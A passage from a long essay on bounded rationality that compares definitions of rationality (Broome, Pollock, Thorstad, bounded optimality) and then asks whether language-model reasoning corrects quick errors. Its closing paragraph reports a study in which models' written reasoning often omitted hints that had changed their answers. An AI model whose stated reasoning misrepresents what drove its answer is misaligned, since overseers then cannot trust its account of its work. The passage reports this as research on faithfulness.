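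Broome replies with a case where the glass does contain gin, as written on the card, but you still don't read it. Your mind is the same in both cases, so leaving the card unread is irrational in both or in neither. In the second case there is no reason not to drink, so ignoring such a reason can't be what makes you irrational. This is a good objection to Lord's explanation, but it doesn't fully vindicate the coherence view, because coherence among your attitudes would explain the irrationality only if you also believe that you ought to check what you drink.

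The larger problem for a limited agent is that too many reasons are available to her. Every label in a supermarket states something a customer is in a position to know, and some would change what she buys. Benjamin Kiesewetter's stricter condition, also reported by Broome, counts only reasons that are part of a person's evidence and so have made some impression on her mind. This reduces the number of reasons, but it also lets her avoid having a reason by not looking. A defender of either view has to say which reasons are worth looking for, and this is difficult without weighing the likely benefit of looking against the time it takes, as the resource-rational shopper does.

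### The same agents under each definition

These definitions lead to quite different judgments of the agent with 100 decisions. The agent scores 800 if it relies on its module, 700 if it reasons every time and 860 if it reasons only about the 20 cases with a warning sign. Assume that it knows these figures and can see the signs without lowering its score.

By the standards of Type II rationality, bounded optimality, resource rationality and winning, the third policy is best because it scores highest. But if the agent's machine couldn't detect the signs, the best it could do would be to rely on the module and score 800, which would make it bounded-optimal. A satisficer that wants 750 points could stop at either of the two highest-scoring policies. A reliabilist would rate constant and selective reasoning equally, because each gives 90 right answers and the points lost by thinking don't make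 any answer less true.

On Broome's view, an agent's score doesn't determine whether it is rational. An agent that reasons every time might care more about accuracy than about points, and its attitudes may then be fully coherent. An agent that believes it ought to check the 20 suspicious cases but doesn't intend to violates his requirement, however well it scores. On the reasons view, only the agent that reasons selectively responds to both of the reasons it has. A warning sign is a reason to distrust the module, and the 2 points are a reason not to think about the other cases.

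An agent with excellent modules and no reasoning gets 95 of the 100 decisions right and scores 950, which makes it the most successful of the four by results. Russell and Subramanian allow for this because they put first what an agent does, "not necessarily what it thinks, or even whether it thinks at all". Broome could also call it rational to a considerable degree if its beliefs and intentions fit together, but he considers the ability to reason an important part of rationality, and this agent lacks it. Whether it responds to reasons depends on how its modules work. If they work like the fielder's module for catching balls, they will not respond to the telephone pole.

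| Definition | Module alone (800) | Reasoning every time (700) | Reasoning on a warning sign (860) | Excellent modules, no reasoning (950) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficing, with 750 as good enough | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Bounded optimality and resource rationality | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes if nothing its machine can run does better |
| Ecological rationality | Suits ordinary cases only | Wasteful in ordinary cases | Suits both kinds of case | Passes while the environment stays the same |
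| Reliabilism | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Coherence | Depends on its attitudes | Depends on its attitudes | Depends on its attitudes | Passes in part |
| Responsiveness to reasons | Fails | Fails | Passes | Depends on its modules |
| Pollock | Passes only if monitoring isn't required | Passes | Passes | Outside the definition |

Pollock's definition favors the agent with 700 points over the one with 800, which is a minor problem for the definition. He could reply, correctly, that a competent reasoner would notice that it was wasting points and decide to reason less. But the supremacy of reasoning doesn't require the agent to consider whether it is reasoning too much. Pollock doesn't apply his standard at all to the agent without reasoning, which is the most successful agent in the table.

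### Control, luck and surroundings

Some of these differences are only about how to use the word "rationality", but others are about what matters in an agent. Suppose two agents both score 860. One would stop trusting its module if it learned that the module had got worse, while the other would keep following a fixed rule whatever it concluded. Their results in their current environment give us no reason to prefer either, but Pollock would prefer the first because its reasoning has control.

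If we judge the two agents over a wider range of environments, including some in which the module deteriorates, the first will do better, and people who care about results will prefer it too. So the disagreement remains only where control never affects how well the agent does. Pollock's position there is odd, because he defines rationality by control but justifies that definition by arguing that a designer would get a better agent by making reasoning supreme.

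The definitions also differ on whether luck affects how rational someone is. In another of Broome's examples, a man with a cedar-shingle roof fills in a form to insure his house and pays the premium without studying the small print. In one version the policy covers him, and in the other a clause excludes roofs like his. He never has a fire, so he never finds out. Broome thinks the man is equally rational in both versions, though he has insured his house, as he ought to, in only one of them.

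One piece of bad luck doesn't count against him under bounded optimality either, because bounded optimality averages over many environments. But the verdict does depend on how common such clauses are. In a country where half of all policies contain one, never reading the small print is probably a bad program, even for someone who doesn't know this. Pollock's view is closer to Broome's here, since whether a man's reasoning can overrule his fast modules doesn't depend on how common the clauses are.

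An external standard also makes it harder to say what exactly is rational. If rationality depends on how well a heuristic fits its environment, it is a property of the two together. Pollock wants to assess the agent itself, but even his "generic" rationality depends on the assumption that the world is complex and uncooperative. In a simple, unchanging world, a designer might reasonably build an agent that doesn't reason.

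### Why have two systems at all?

The number of ways of thinking an agent should have also depends partly on how varied the world is. In *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?* (2017), Milli, Lieder and Griffiths start from the fact that choosing the best amount of thought for every decision is far too hard. An agent could simplify the choice by having only a few cognitive systems, each doing a different amount of computing, and choosing among them. In *A rational reinterpretation of dual-process theories* (2021), they ask why people would have two such systems rather than one or many.

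They answer that extra systems make an agent more flexible, but choosing between them takes more time and effort. The agent with 100 decisions, for example, scores 860 with its module and its reasoning. Suppose that 10 of the 20 cases with a warning sign are fairly easy, and that a quick check gets 9 of those 10 right but subtracts half a point each time it is used. Adding this check as a third system gains an average of 1.5 points in each of the 10 cases, which raises the score to 875. But the agent now has to choose among three systems in all 100 cases. If that subtracts a further 0.2 points each time, the score falls to 855, and the agent would do better with two systems. If no case carried a warning sign, the module alone would earn 9 points per decision and the agent would have no use for a second system.

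Milli and colleagues worked this out for a single choice between two options and for a series of choices in which each action, together with chance, determines the situation the agent faces next. They found that the best number of systems depends on how variable the environment is and how much effort it takes to choose between systems. When the best number was two, one system was fast and prone to error and the other was slow and accurate. In the later paper, they conclude that under a plausible range of conditions an agent does best with a fast system that doesn't deliberate at all and a slow one that does.

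These results concern model agents, so they don't show that people have two systems for this reason, or even that people have exactly two. But they give anyone who judges agents by outcomes a reason to want the kind of agent Pollock describes. Pollock argued from the design stance that an agent needs both modules and reasoning, and the calculation here leads to the same arrangement without assuming that reasoning has authority. The results also suggest why an agent that has reasoned its way to a conclusion should usually follow it: the slow system is more accurate, and the agent has already made the effort of using it. In these conditions, the best program would probably include something very like Pollock's override.

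In these models, however, the agent chooses which system to use, whereas Pollock's modules, like the fast processes that Evans and Stanovich describe, supply an answer by default, and reasoning may then intervene. Whatever chooses between the systems determines whether reasoning is used at all, and it has to be quick, or choosing would take more time and effort than it saved. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that even a resource-rational mind might have to rely on heuristics for choosing heuristics. If so, a quick rule may control when Pollock's "reasoning sitting on top" is used.

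The slow system is also more accurate only on average, and it may be worse in some recognisable kind of case, as the goalkeeper's predictions were. Someone who cares about results would willingly give an agent a fixed rule to trust the module in those cases. Pollock would accept the rule if the agent had adopted it by reasoning or could drop it by reasoning. If the rule is right but neither condition holds, the agent could be bounded-optimal and still not fully rational in Pollock's sense.

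## Can any agent with limited time be fully rational?

Whether a limited agent can be rational depends on the definition of rationality. The most demanding definition is ideal rationality, which requires meeting the Standard Picture perfectly, however much thinking that takes. No agent with anything like a human's range of beliefs could achieve it, and a faster brain would hardly help.

### Checking beliefs for consistency

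An ideally rational agent has consistent beliefs. The most obvious way to check consistency is with a truth table, which has a row for every combination of true and false among the basic statements that make up the beliefs. The beliefs are consistent if at least one row makes them all true. Three independent statements need 2³ = 8 rows, and each further statement doubles the number.

Christopher Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each row of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton. Even if it ran for 20 billion years, then an estimate of the age of the universe, it could not finish the table for beliefs built from only 138 independent statements, because that table has 2¹³⁸, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹, rows.

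His figures hold up. A proton is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres across, so light crosses it in about 5.7 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds. Checking the whole table would take

3.5 × 10⁴¹ × 5.7 × 10⁻²⁴ ≈ 2 × 10¹⁸ seconds

or about 63 billion years. Astronomers now think the universe is about 13.8 billion years old, so 136 statements would already be too many. But the exact assumptions hardly matter, since a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more statements in the same time.

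Cherniak's example shows only that one method is hopeless. Engineers check chip designs with programs that often settle questions about thousands of basic statements by ruling out huge blocks of rows at once. But computer scientists know of no method that is quick on every question of this kind, and most think there isn't one. Nobody has proved this. It would follow from P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though a proposed solution is easy to check.

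### Why probabilities are no easier

An agent can't avoid the difficulty by assigning probabilities to its beliefs. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact probabilistic inference in Bayesian networks is, in general, at least as hard as checking consistency. A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from each event to the events that directly depend on it, and a small table of probabilities for each event. Thirty yes-or-no events have about a billion combinations, but a network can store the probabilities of all of them in 240 numbers if each event depends directly on at most three others.

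Turning a logic puzzle into a network shows why inference can still be hard. Each basic statement is true or false depending on the flip of its own fair coin, and a further event happens exactly when the results satisfy all the puzzle's conditions. The probability of this event is above zero if the puzzle has a solution and zero otherwise. So anyone who could always work out such probabilities quickly could also quickly check whether a puzzle's conditions are consistent.

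Accepting rough probabilities only sometimes makes an agent's calculations easy. If just one combination of 138 coins solves the puzzle, the chance of tossing it is about 3 × 10⁻⁴², which an agent could treat as zero for most purposes. It could get a reasonable estimate by simulating ten thousand sets of tosses and counting the successes. But an agent also needs conditional probabilities, which measure how likely one thing is given another. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that even approximating these is hard in general, for any allowed error below 0.5.

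An agent that could quickly make even these crude estimates could quickly solve any such puzzle. It first estimates the probability that the first coin landed heads, given that the coins solved the puzzle. If no solution had heads there, the true probability would be 0 and the estimate would have to be below 0.5. So if the estimate is 0.5 or more, some solution has heads there, and if it is lower, some solution has tails. The agent treats that result as known and asks about the second coin. After 138 questions it has a complete combination, which it can easily check. If the combination fails, the puzzle had no solution.

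Both results are about the hardest cases. If P ≠ NP, no method is quick for every network, but a particular agent's beliefs may form an easy one. For example, exact inference is quick when each event depends directly on only a few others and no two events are connected by more than one route.

A problem can also be easy even with a vast number of possible states. In *Against Optimality*, Pollock imagines a table with 300 blocks and a button for each. You have 300 turns. Pushing a button costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to remove that block, and you get $100 if it succeeds. The arm always removes a clean block but removes a greasy one only one time in ten, and each block has an even chance of being greasy. Between turns you can pay $1 to see which blocks are left. Each block may be on or off the table and greasy or clean, so there are 2⁶⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁸⁰, possible states.

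Everyone Pollock gave this problem to quickly found the best plan, which is to push each button once and never look. A first push has a 55% chance of success, so it is worth 0.55 × $100 − $2 = $53 on average. If the first push fails, the block must be greasy, so a second push is worth only 0.1 × $100 − $2 = $8, and it uses up a turn. Yet none of the planning programs of the day that Pollock surveyed could solve the problem. A limited agent can evidently make the ideal choice in some very large problems, though not in all.

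### Knowing all of logic

Probability theory also assigns every logical truth a probability of 1. An ideally rational agent must therefore be certain of every theorem, including those nobody has proved. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience.

Suppose someone offers a man odds of 20 to 1 that the ten-millionth decimal digit of π is a 7. He has a minute to decide and no computer. It seems sensible to treat the ten digits as equally likely, which makes a $1 bet worth 0.1 × $20 − 0.9 × $1 = $1.10 on average. But the digit is fixed by arithmetic, so an ideally rational agent would give the right digit a probability of 1 and the others 0. By that standard, the man is mistaken to give 7 a probability of 10%, whether or not the digit is a 7.

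Hughes, in *Non-Ideal Epistemic Rationality*, looks for a standard better suited to people. He describes an extremely difficult theorem that nobody has discovered yet. A mind without limits, which he calls SuperMind, would prove it effortlessly and believe it. Hughes can't prove it, so he suspends judgement, and he thinks this is rational. The difference, he argues, is that SuperMind can reliably get the theorem right, whereas he would be guessing. In his view, it is rational to believe something only if you can form a belief on the question in a way that reliably gets it right. If you can't, you should suspend judgement for that reason.

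A limited agent can meet this standard, but how easily depends on what counts as something the agent can do. Hughes might be able to prove the theorem after many years of study and with drugs that don't exist yet. He excludes this by holding fixed his school mathematics and his lack of such drugs. That is reasonable, but it is less clear whether to exclude an hour's work with a pencil. If an hour would settle a question reliably, his rule seems to require him to form a belief about it, however little the question matters. There are thousands of questions that anyone could settle this way, but people have few spare hours. The agent has to decide which questions deserve the time, and that decision also takes thought.

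### Deciding how to decide

*Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad 2022) shows how choosing how to decide leads to a regress. If you are deciding how much to save for retirement this year, you face a choice between sums, which Thorstad calls D₀. But you could also choose how to work out the sum, and adding those options gives a larger problem, D₁. Adding ways of choosing how to work it out gives D₂, and so on without end. Each problem seems to improve on the last in the same way, so it is hard to say which one you face.

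Thinking at higher levels presumably stops being worthwhile quite soon. Suppose the first three levels improve your decision by 8, 4 and 2 points, but take 1, 2 and 4 points' worth of effort. It would be best to stop after the second level, because the third brings a net loss of 2 points. But to discover this you would have to think about how many levels to use, which also takes effort. Some theorists have tried to find the best choice at the limit of the series. Thorstad objects that problems so far up the series have little to do with those that limited agents face.

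His other paradox arises when a good way of deciding leads to a bad decision. A woman looking for a hotel room takes the first one that costs less than $150, is within five miles of her conference and comes with breakfast. This is a sensible way to save time, but it makes her pass over an excellent room for $100 that is six miles away and book a barely adequate one for $149. If you pointed this out, she would probably change her mind. The economist Frank Knight held that when deliberation takes more time and effort than it is worth, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational", which sounds like a contradiction.

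We could avoid the contradiction by judging a decision only by the deliberation behind it, as in Simon's procedural rationality. Then booking the $149 room is rational because the woman chose it in a sensible way. Or we could lower the standard for decisions, so that booking any satisfactory room is rational. Thorstad objects that, by this lower standard, it would also be rational to sell a house for a satisfactory price when the seller could get more with no extra delay or risk.

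### Judging each level separately

Thorstad proposes level separation, which means judging an act separately from the deliberation behind it and from any thinking about how to deliberate. Each is judged by whether it is the best option at its own level. On this view, booking the $149 room was irrational because a better room was available. Using the quick rule was rational if no other way of choosing had a higher expected utility, counting the effort. These verdicts don't conflict, because the first is about the act and the second is about the deliberation.

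The agent with 100 decisions shows why it helps to judge a policy separately from the decisions it produces. Its best policy is to reason only about the 20 cases with a warning sign, which leaves the module's 8 mistakes in the 80 ordinary cases uncorrected. If a good policy made every resulting decision rational, we would have to call those 8 mistakes rational too. Level separation lets us criticise the mistakes and still approve of the policy. Thorstad takes a similar view of the bat-and-ball problem. Nobody has time to check every answer that comes to mind, so someone who monitors their thinking perfectly rationally will sometimes let through an irrational belief, such as that the ball costs 10 cents.

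He also argues against the lower standard by noting that people take back their wrong answers once someone shows them the mistake, since they could stick to those answers if they were rational. But this shows only that keeping the answer would be irrational after the correction. It leaves open whether the answer was irrational before.

Level separation deals with the regress by treating the series as several problems, each with its own best option. You face only the problems in which you can actually make a choice, and on many views there are just a few. You can choose a sum rationally without first having chosen rationally how to choose it. This seems right, so the regress doesn't make rational choice impossible. But level separation doesn't determine when an agent should stop thinking. Thorstad points to the increasingly popular view that people decide when to stop largely by the feelings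 that accompany thinking, perhaps a sense that something is wrong with an answer. If so, something very like a fast module ends the regress in practice.

But a limited agent will rarely be rational at every level, because the best way of deciding leads to some irrational acts. It is also unclear which probabilities we should use to judge an act. If we use those of an ideally rational agent, the man who bets on a 7 acts irrationally unless the digit is a 7, although he could not have worked out the digit in a minute. If we use the probabilities he could work out in that minute, his limits affect how we judge his act as well as his deliberation, so the levels are no longer entirely separate.

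### A best program exists

Bounded optimality requires only that the agent run the best program for its machine. Russell and Subramanian give a simple argument that such a program exists. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has 2²⁶, or about 67 million, bits, so it can hold at most 2 to the power of 2²⁶ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Because the number of programs is finite, at least one has the highest average utility across the environments the agent might face. Any program with that average utility is bounded-optimal.

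The argument works only if every program has a definite average utility and the machine's memory is finite. If the agent could always add memory, there might be no best program, just as there is no largest number below 1. But every real machine has finite memory, so a limited agent can be bounded-optimal in principle.

Nobody could find the best program by testing that many one by one. Russell and Subramanian say they cannot yet name the best chess program for an 8-megabyte computer. They have more success with a much smaller set of programs, for a simulated machine that sorts letters using 40 neural networks, of which the slower ones read addresses more accurately. A program runs some of the networks in order and uses the best answer it has when the next letter arrives. Russell and Subramanian prove that they need to consider only programs that run the networks in order of accuracy, which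 still leaves 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. By building up the best program from shorter ones, they can find it in roughly a million steps. At the most favourable rate of letter arrival, it does about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware.

An agent that has to learn its procedures from experience can also get close to the best program of this kind. Suppose each procedure it learns is worth at most 0.02 less than the best one that takes the same time, and its estimate of each procedure's value is off by at most 0.01. Russell and Subramanian prove that the program it builds will be worth at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04 less than the best. With enough training examples, the agent can make it very likely that its errors are this small. But these results depend on the programs having a very simple form, and Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to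 achieve for a wider range of programs.

They therefore define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which allows the agent a faster machine. A program *l* meets it if there is some fixed number *k* such that

V\*(*l*, *kM*, *n*, **E**) ≥ V\*(*l′*, *M*, *n*, **E**)

for every rival program *l′* and every level of complexity *n* above some minimum. V\* is the lowest value a program gets in any environment of that complexity, and *kM* is the machine *M* made *k* times as fast. In other words, the program needs only a faster machine to do at least as well as any rival in difficult environments, judged by their worst results.

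This makes it possible to write a good program without knowing what deadlines the agent will face. The machine described earlier has procedures A, B and C, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. One solution is to run the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. For this machine, that means doing nothing, then running A twice, then C. On a machine four times as fast, A first finishes after 0.5 seconds and C after 2.75. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in ten seconds, this program is worth about 0.55, compared with 0.25 for the best program on the original machine, A followed by B.

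But the agent has to act with the machine it has. The doubling program is not quite bounded-optimal even on the faster machine, where running C alone would be worth about 0.58. The weaker standard also permits any fixed *k*, and a program that needs a machine a million times as fast would not help a driver who has to brake now. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with a program that needs a machine *k* times as fast, unless *k* were enormous.

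### Authority that reasoning rarely uses

Pollock's supremacy of reasoning is easier to achieve, provided that reasoning can have authority without constantly exercising it. Suppose a designer builds an agent that acts on its module's output unless it has already reasoned its way to a different conclusion, which it then acts on instead. The agent might reason about only 2 decisions in 100, but its reasoning would prevail whenever the two conflicted. This design doesn't require unlimited time. The agent must also reason competently, but it can do so by following good rules as far as time allows, without finding every inconsistency in its beliefs.

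The design could fail if reasoning cannot overrule some of the modules. In *Framing the web*, Stephens (2014) argues that people can revise their beliefs in a reasonable time only because they rely heavily on closed-off modules and heuristics. He thinks this reliance makes some beliefs essentially unrevisable and some inconsistencies permanent. He explains certain delusions this way, including the Capgras delusion, in which someone believes that an impostor has replaced a person close to them.

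If Stephens is right, humans can't be fully rational, but other limited agents might be. People can stop believing the Müller-Lyer illusion even though they can't stop seeing it. Reasoning only has to control what a module's output affects, not how the module works, and a designer could give it that control.

Delusions are more troubling for Pollock's test when the faulty module also supplies the evidence for reasoning. A man whose wife seems like a stranger to him might reason carefully from that impression and conclude that she is an impostor. His reasoning then never conflicts with the module, so he passes the test despite the delusion.

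Short deadlines create a different problem. Suppose an agent makes 200 decisions a day and has one second for each, but its reasoning takes three seconds. The agent satisfies Pollock's definition because of the words "given time", but it would behave the same way if it couldn't reason at all.

If the agent has ten quiet minutes every evening, it can review the day's mistakes and change which modules it relies on. If this raises its success rate from 80% to 85%, it gets ten more decisions right every day without ever overruling a module in the moment. The agent can therefore meet the definition of rationality without constantly using its authority over the modules, as long as it has some opportunity to use it. If it never has one, it meets the definition only in an empty sense.

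### Reasoning that never finishes

More time doesn't guarantee that reasoning will finish. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every statement in standard logic, whether it follows from given premises. A program can list the consequences one after another, but a statement that hasn't appeared yet may still appear later or may never appear.

Defeasible reasoning is harder still. To be sure that a belief will survive, an agent must know that no undefeated defeater will ever turn up, and it can't learn this from the defeaters it has found so far. Pollock notes that a program can't, in general, even list all the beliefs that would survive. He proved that if the rules of reasoning are well behaved, the problem is what logicians call Δ₂, which means that a program can eventually settle on the right answer to each question by revising its earlier answers,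 but it may never be able to tell that it has settled.

Pollock therefore distinguished justified beliefs from warranted ones. A belief is justified if the agent's reasoning so far supports it, and warranted if unlimited reasoning from the same evidence would still support it. Suppose a treasurer carefully adds up a column of figures and gets 4,310, but she carried a digit wrongly and the total is 4,210. Her belief is justified until she discovers the mistake, but it was never warranted. She can discover the mistake by rechecking her sum, without any new evidence.

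A limited agent can be fully rational at any moment if rationality requires it to follow the reasoning it has done so far. If rationality instead required all of the agent's beliefs to be warranted, the agent could achieve it only by luck, and usually couldn't know that it had. Pollock applies the first approach to action, saying that agents must choose based on the current state of their reasoning because they can't wait for all possible reasoning to end. The treasurer should therefore report 4,310 if the meeting is about to start. If she has an hour to spare and a large payment depends on the total, she should probably check it first.

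### Acting on good enough plans

In *Publications* (2013), Pollock describes his book *Thinking about Acting* as asking what he should do "given that I am who I am, with all my actual cognitive limitations". *Against Optimality* defends part of his answer, that agents should not look for the best possible plan.

He argues that for any plan, there is usually another with a higher expected value. Suppose a robot has to deliver a document to either of two offices, and delivering it to the first is worth 10 and to the second 8. The first plan is better than the second, but delivering to the second office and then recharging the battery is worth 13. Delivering to the first office and recharging is worth 15, but adding another errand to the second-office plan can beat that too. If the robot may adopt a plan only when no competing plan has a higher expected value, it may never be able to adopt any.

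This seems to contradict the proof that a best program exists. But Pollock allows plans of any length, whereas a robot with finite memory can store only finitely many plans, and at least one must be the best. That plan might fill the robot's memory with arrangements for the rest of its existence, and the robot would have no realistic way to find it. Pollock's secondary objection, that agents couldn't find an optimal plan, is therefore the stronger one for real agents.

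Pollock proposes that an agent should keep improving what he calls its master plan, which combines all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out. If *M* is the master plan and *C* is a possible change to it, the agent should make the change when

EV(*M* with change *C*) > EV(*M*)

where EV is expected value. An agent with no plans can start with any plan that is better than doing nothing.

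An agent may have to change several plans at once. In one of Pollock's examples, an agent has a one-ton truck and needs to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver. Delivering the gold is worth 100 and the silver 60, each trip costs 10, and carrying both together does 30 worth of damage to the truck on average. A single trip with both is worth 160 − 10 − 30 = 120. Two separate trips are worth 160 − 20 = 140, so the agent should drop its plan for the combined trip and adopt plans for both separate trips. Replacing the combined trip with a trip for the gold alone would reduce the value to 90.

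To keep this manageable, Pollock lets the agent assume that a new plan adds its own value to the master plan unless there is reason to think that the plans interfere. Without this assumption, he says, he would have to replan his entire life to make a sandwich for lunch. When the time comes to act, the agent follows the best plan it has found so far, and it keeps looking for improvements. This differs from satisficing, in which an agent would keep a satisfactory plan even after finding a better one.

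A limited agent can follow this rule, but the rule doesn't specify how long to search. Suppose an unemployed man is offered a poor job and has a week to reply. Accepting is better than having no job, so accepting at once satisfies the rule, even if a better offer is likely to come tomorrow. Pollock could point out that waiting until Friday is also a plan, and a better one. But the man has to think of it first, and Pollock acknowledges that a complete theory must explain how agents select the changes they consider.

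Limited agents can therefore act rationally on unfinished reasoning by some definitions, but not by all of them:

| Definition | Can a bounded agent meet it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal rationality | No, except in small or easy problems | It requires logical omniscience and inferences that are intractable in general |
| Type II rationality | Not in general | Finding the best deliberation for each decision may take longer than the decision allows |
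| Level separation | At each level, but rarely at all of them | The best way of deciding sometimes leads to a worse act |
| Satisficing | Yes, if its aspiration level is realistic | It can stop at the first option that is good enough |
| Bounded optimality and resource rationality | Yes, in principle | A finite machine or brain has a best program or strategy, though finding it may be infeasible |
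| Asymptotic bounded optimality | Yes, for some kinds of problem | The program may fall short by an amount that a fixed increase in speed would make up |
| Ecological rationality | Yes, in a suitable environment | A simple heuristic can fit the environment well |
| Reliabilism | Yes | It can suspend judgement where it has no reliable way to form a belief |
| Winning | To some degree | It can improve its results without finding the best method |
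| Coherence | In part | It can remove the conflicts it notices, but has no quick way to find them all |
| Minimal rationality | Yes | It needs to make only some of the appropriate inferences |
| Responsiveness to reasons | Only if few reasons count | It can't consider everything that it is in a position to know |
| Supremacy of reasoning, checking every output first | No | Many outputs have to take effect before reasoning could check them |
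| Supremacy of reasoning, following conclusions reached so far | Yes | Reasoning can prevail in every disagreement without examining every output |
| Supremacy of reasoning, with only warranted beliefs | Only by luck | Defeasible reasoning may never finish, and the agent often can't tell when it has settled |

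## When would an AI agent count as rational?

A limited agent can meet Pollock's definition if the definition is read as requiring only that the agent follow the reasoning it has done so far. Pollock tried to write a computer program that works this way, called OSCAR. According to Hitchcock, he believed that a finished system of this kind would have thoughts and feelings much as people do, and so would have the moral standing of a human being.

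### How OSCAR works

OSCAR links belief and action in a loop. The agent evaluates the situation it believes it is in and adopts goals for making that situation more likable. The practical side of the program then queries the epistemic side for a plan that would achieve a goal. In one of Pollock's demonstrations, the agent is in a library and the goal is to know the time. OSCAR works backwards from the goal. Knowing the time requires reading the clock, which requires being at the clock, and the agent can get there from the library. The finished plan is to go to the clock and read it.

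The agent couldn't have found out the time just by thinking. Pollock's design therefore lets an unanswered question become a goal in its own right. The agent acts to get the information, forms a new belief from what it sees, and may change its plans as a result.

OSCAR can also withdraw a conclusion without any new information. Pollock tested it on a puzzle that had troubled AI researchers for years. At time 20 a man is alive and a gun is loaded. At time 30 someone fires the gun at him, and if it is still loaded, he will be dead 10 units of time later. The puzzle is whether he is alive at time 50. OSCAR first concludes that he is, by assuming that things stay as they were. But the same assumption implies that the gun stayed loaded, in which case the shot killed him. These arguments would normally cancel out, like the conflicting reports about the rain. Pollock had added a rule that a known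 cause of change undercuts the assumption that nothing changed, so OSCAR withdraws its first answer and concludes that the man is dead.

In *The Theoretical Basis*, a chapter of OSCAR's manual, Pollock describes a version that has an interface for fast modules but no modules. He also says that he hasn't fully implemented the practical level. But in his later paper, he claims that the whole architecture except reflexive cognition has been running since the early 1990s. He still calls it the skeleton of an agent, which needs sensors, limbs and more rules of inference.

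OSCAR had no fast modules for its reasoning to overrule, and no reflexive cognition with which to redirect its own thinking. Pollock's definition of rationality depends on both. He had shown that a computer can do sophisticated defeasible reasoning, but he hadn't yet tested whether reasoning could govern a whole agent.

OSCAR's design does prevent it from acting against its own conclusions. The program adopts a plan by concluding that the plan should be adopted, which Pollock calls a "technical trick" for handling decisions as if they were beliefs. Once OSCAR concludes that a step is ready to carry out, it passes the step to a component that starts the action. An agent built like this couldn't conclude that smoking was a mistake and then light the cigarette anyway, because the component acts only on conclusions, not on cravings.

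Most AI researchers define a rational agent by its performance, without requiring it to reason. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) takes the usual definition from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which a rational agent acts to achieve the best outcome, or the best expected outcome. Bounded optimality adapts this definition to the machine's limits. A program that plays noughts and crosses from a stored table of best moves is perfectly rational by the textbook definition, but Pollock's definition doesn't apply to it. To use the textbook definition, someone must also decide what counts as good performance. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi point out that some AI systems seem irrational only because people judge them by a different measure from the one used in training.

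### Is written reasoning a supervisor?

The AI agents discussed here are built on language models, programs that have learned from huge amounts of text to continue a text one small piece at a time. Many of these models can either answer a question at once or write out their reasoning first. Companies use reinforcement learning to train some of them, called reasoning models, to write at length before answering. Reinforcement learning rewards good results, which makes whatever led to them more likely in future. A language model becomes an AI agent when people connect it to tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending emails.

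The same network produces an AI agent's immediate answer and its written reasoning, so the reasoning is not a separate supervisor checking the output of a fast module. The immediate answer comes quickly and without visible steps. The reasoning as a whole is slower, but the network produces each word of it in the same way. The reasoning differs only in that each new word depends on the words already written, so an early step can affect a later one.

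This doesn't disqualify language models, because Pollock's definition depends on which conclusion prevails, not on whether separate machinery produced it. Human reasoning also relies on fast processes, as Kornblith's example of choosing a topic to teach showed. But a supervisor that comes from the same network as the process it supervises is likely to make the same mistakes.

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions twice, once immediately and once after reasoning, and gets 20 wrong each time. If the mistakes were independent, we would expect both answers to be right on 64 questions and both wrong on 4, so when the answers agreed they would be right 94% of the time. But if 15 of the 20 mistakes are on the same questions, both answers are right on 75 and both wrong on 15. The answers then agree on 90 questions, but are right on only 83% of them. The reasoning is equally accurate in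 both cases, but in the second its agreement with the immediate answer is much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

A reasoning model also usually has no immediate answer to override, because it writes out its reasoning before answering. To find out whether the reasoning changed the answer, an experimenter has to run the model with and without reasoning.

### Does reasoning correct quick errors?

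In 2023 Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski tested a series of OpenAI models on trick questions like the bat-and-ball problem. The early models gave the tempting wrong answer more often as they grew larger. The ChatGPT models mostly answered correctly, even when the researchers prevented them from writing out any reasoning. As with people, a right answer isn't evidence that slow reasoning corrected a fast response.

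Written reasoning made a clearer difference in a game with 10 buttons, each of which pays a random amount around its own fixed average. The player has 50 presses to earn as much as possible, so it should try enough buttons to find a good one and then mostly press that one. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested three sizes of Google's Gemma2 model on this game, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 25% of the buttons. With it, the smallest model tried 40% and the other two 65%.

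The smallest model also had a habit that closely resembles a fast module. When the record of earlier presses contained many repetitions of one button, it tended to choose that button again, regardless of its reward. The largest model mostly avoided this habit, but it still settled too early on the best button it had found. With 20 buttons available, even the largest models tried only 45% of them.

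Longer reasoning often helps on difficult questions too. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) found that models did better on a set of hard science questions with a larger reasoning budget. But the paper also cites several studies in which longer reasoning made performance worse.

These comparisons show whether reasoning helps overall, but not how often it overrides a quick error. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right immediately and 75 right after reasoning. It may have corrected 15 wrong answers, or it may have corrected 25 and spoiled 10 right ones. We can't tell which without comparing the two answers to each question. Even then, we would need to know that the reasoning caused the changes.

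### Does the written reasoning determine the answer?

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues tested models for faithfulness in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, and picked out the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

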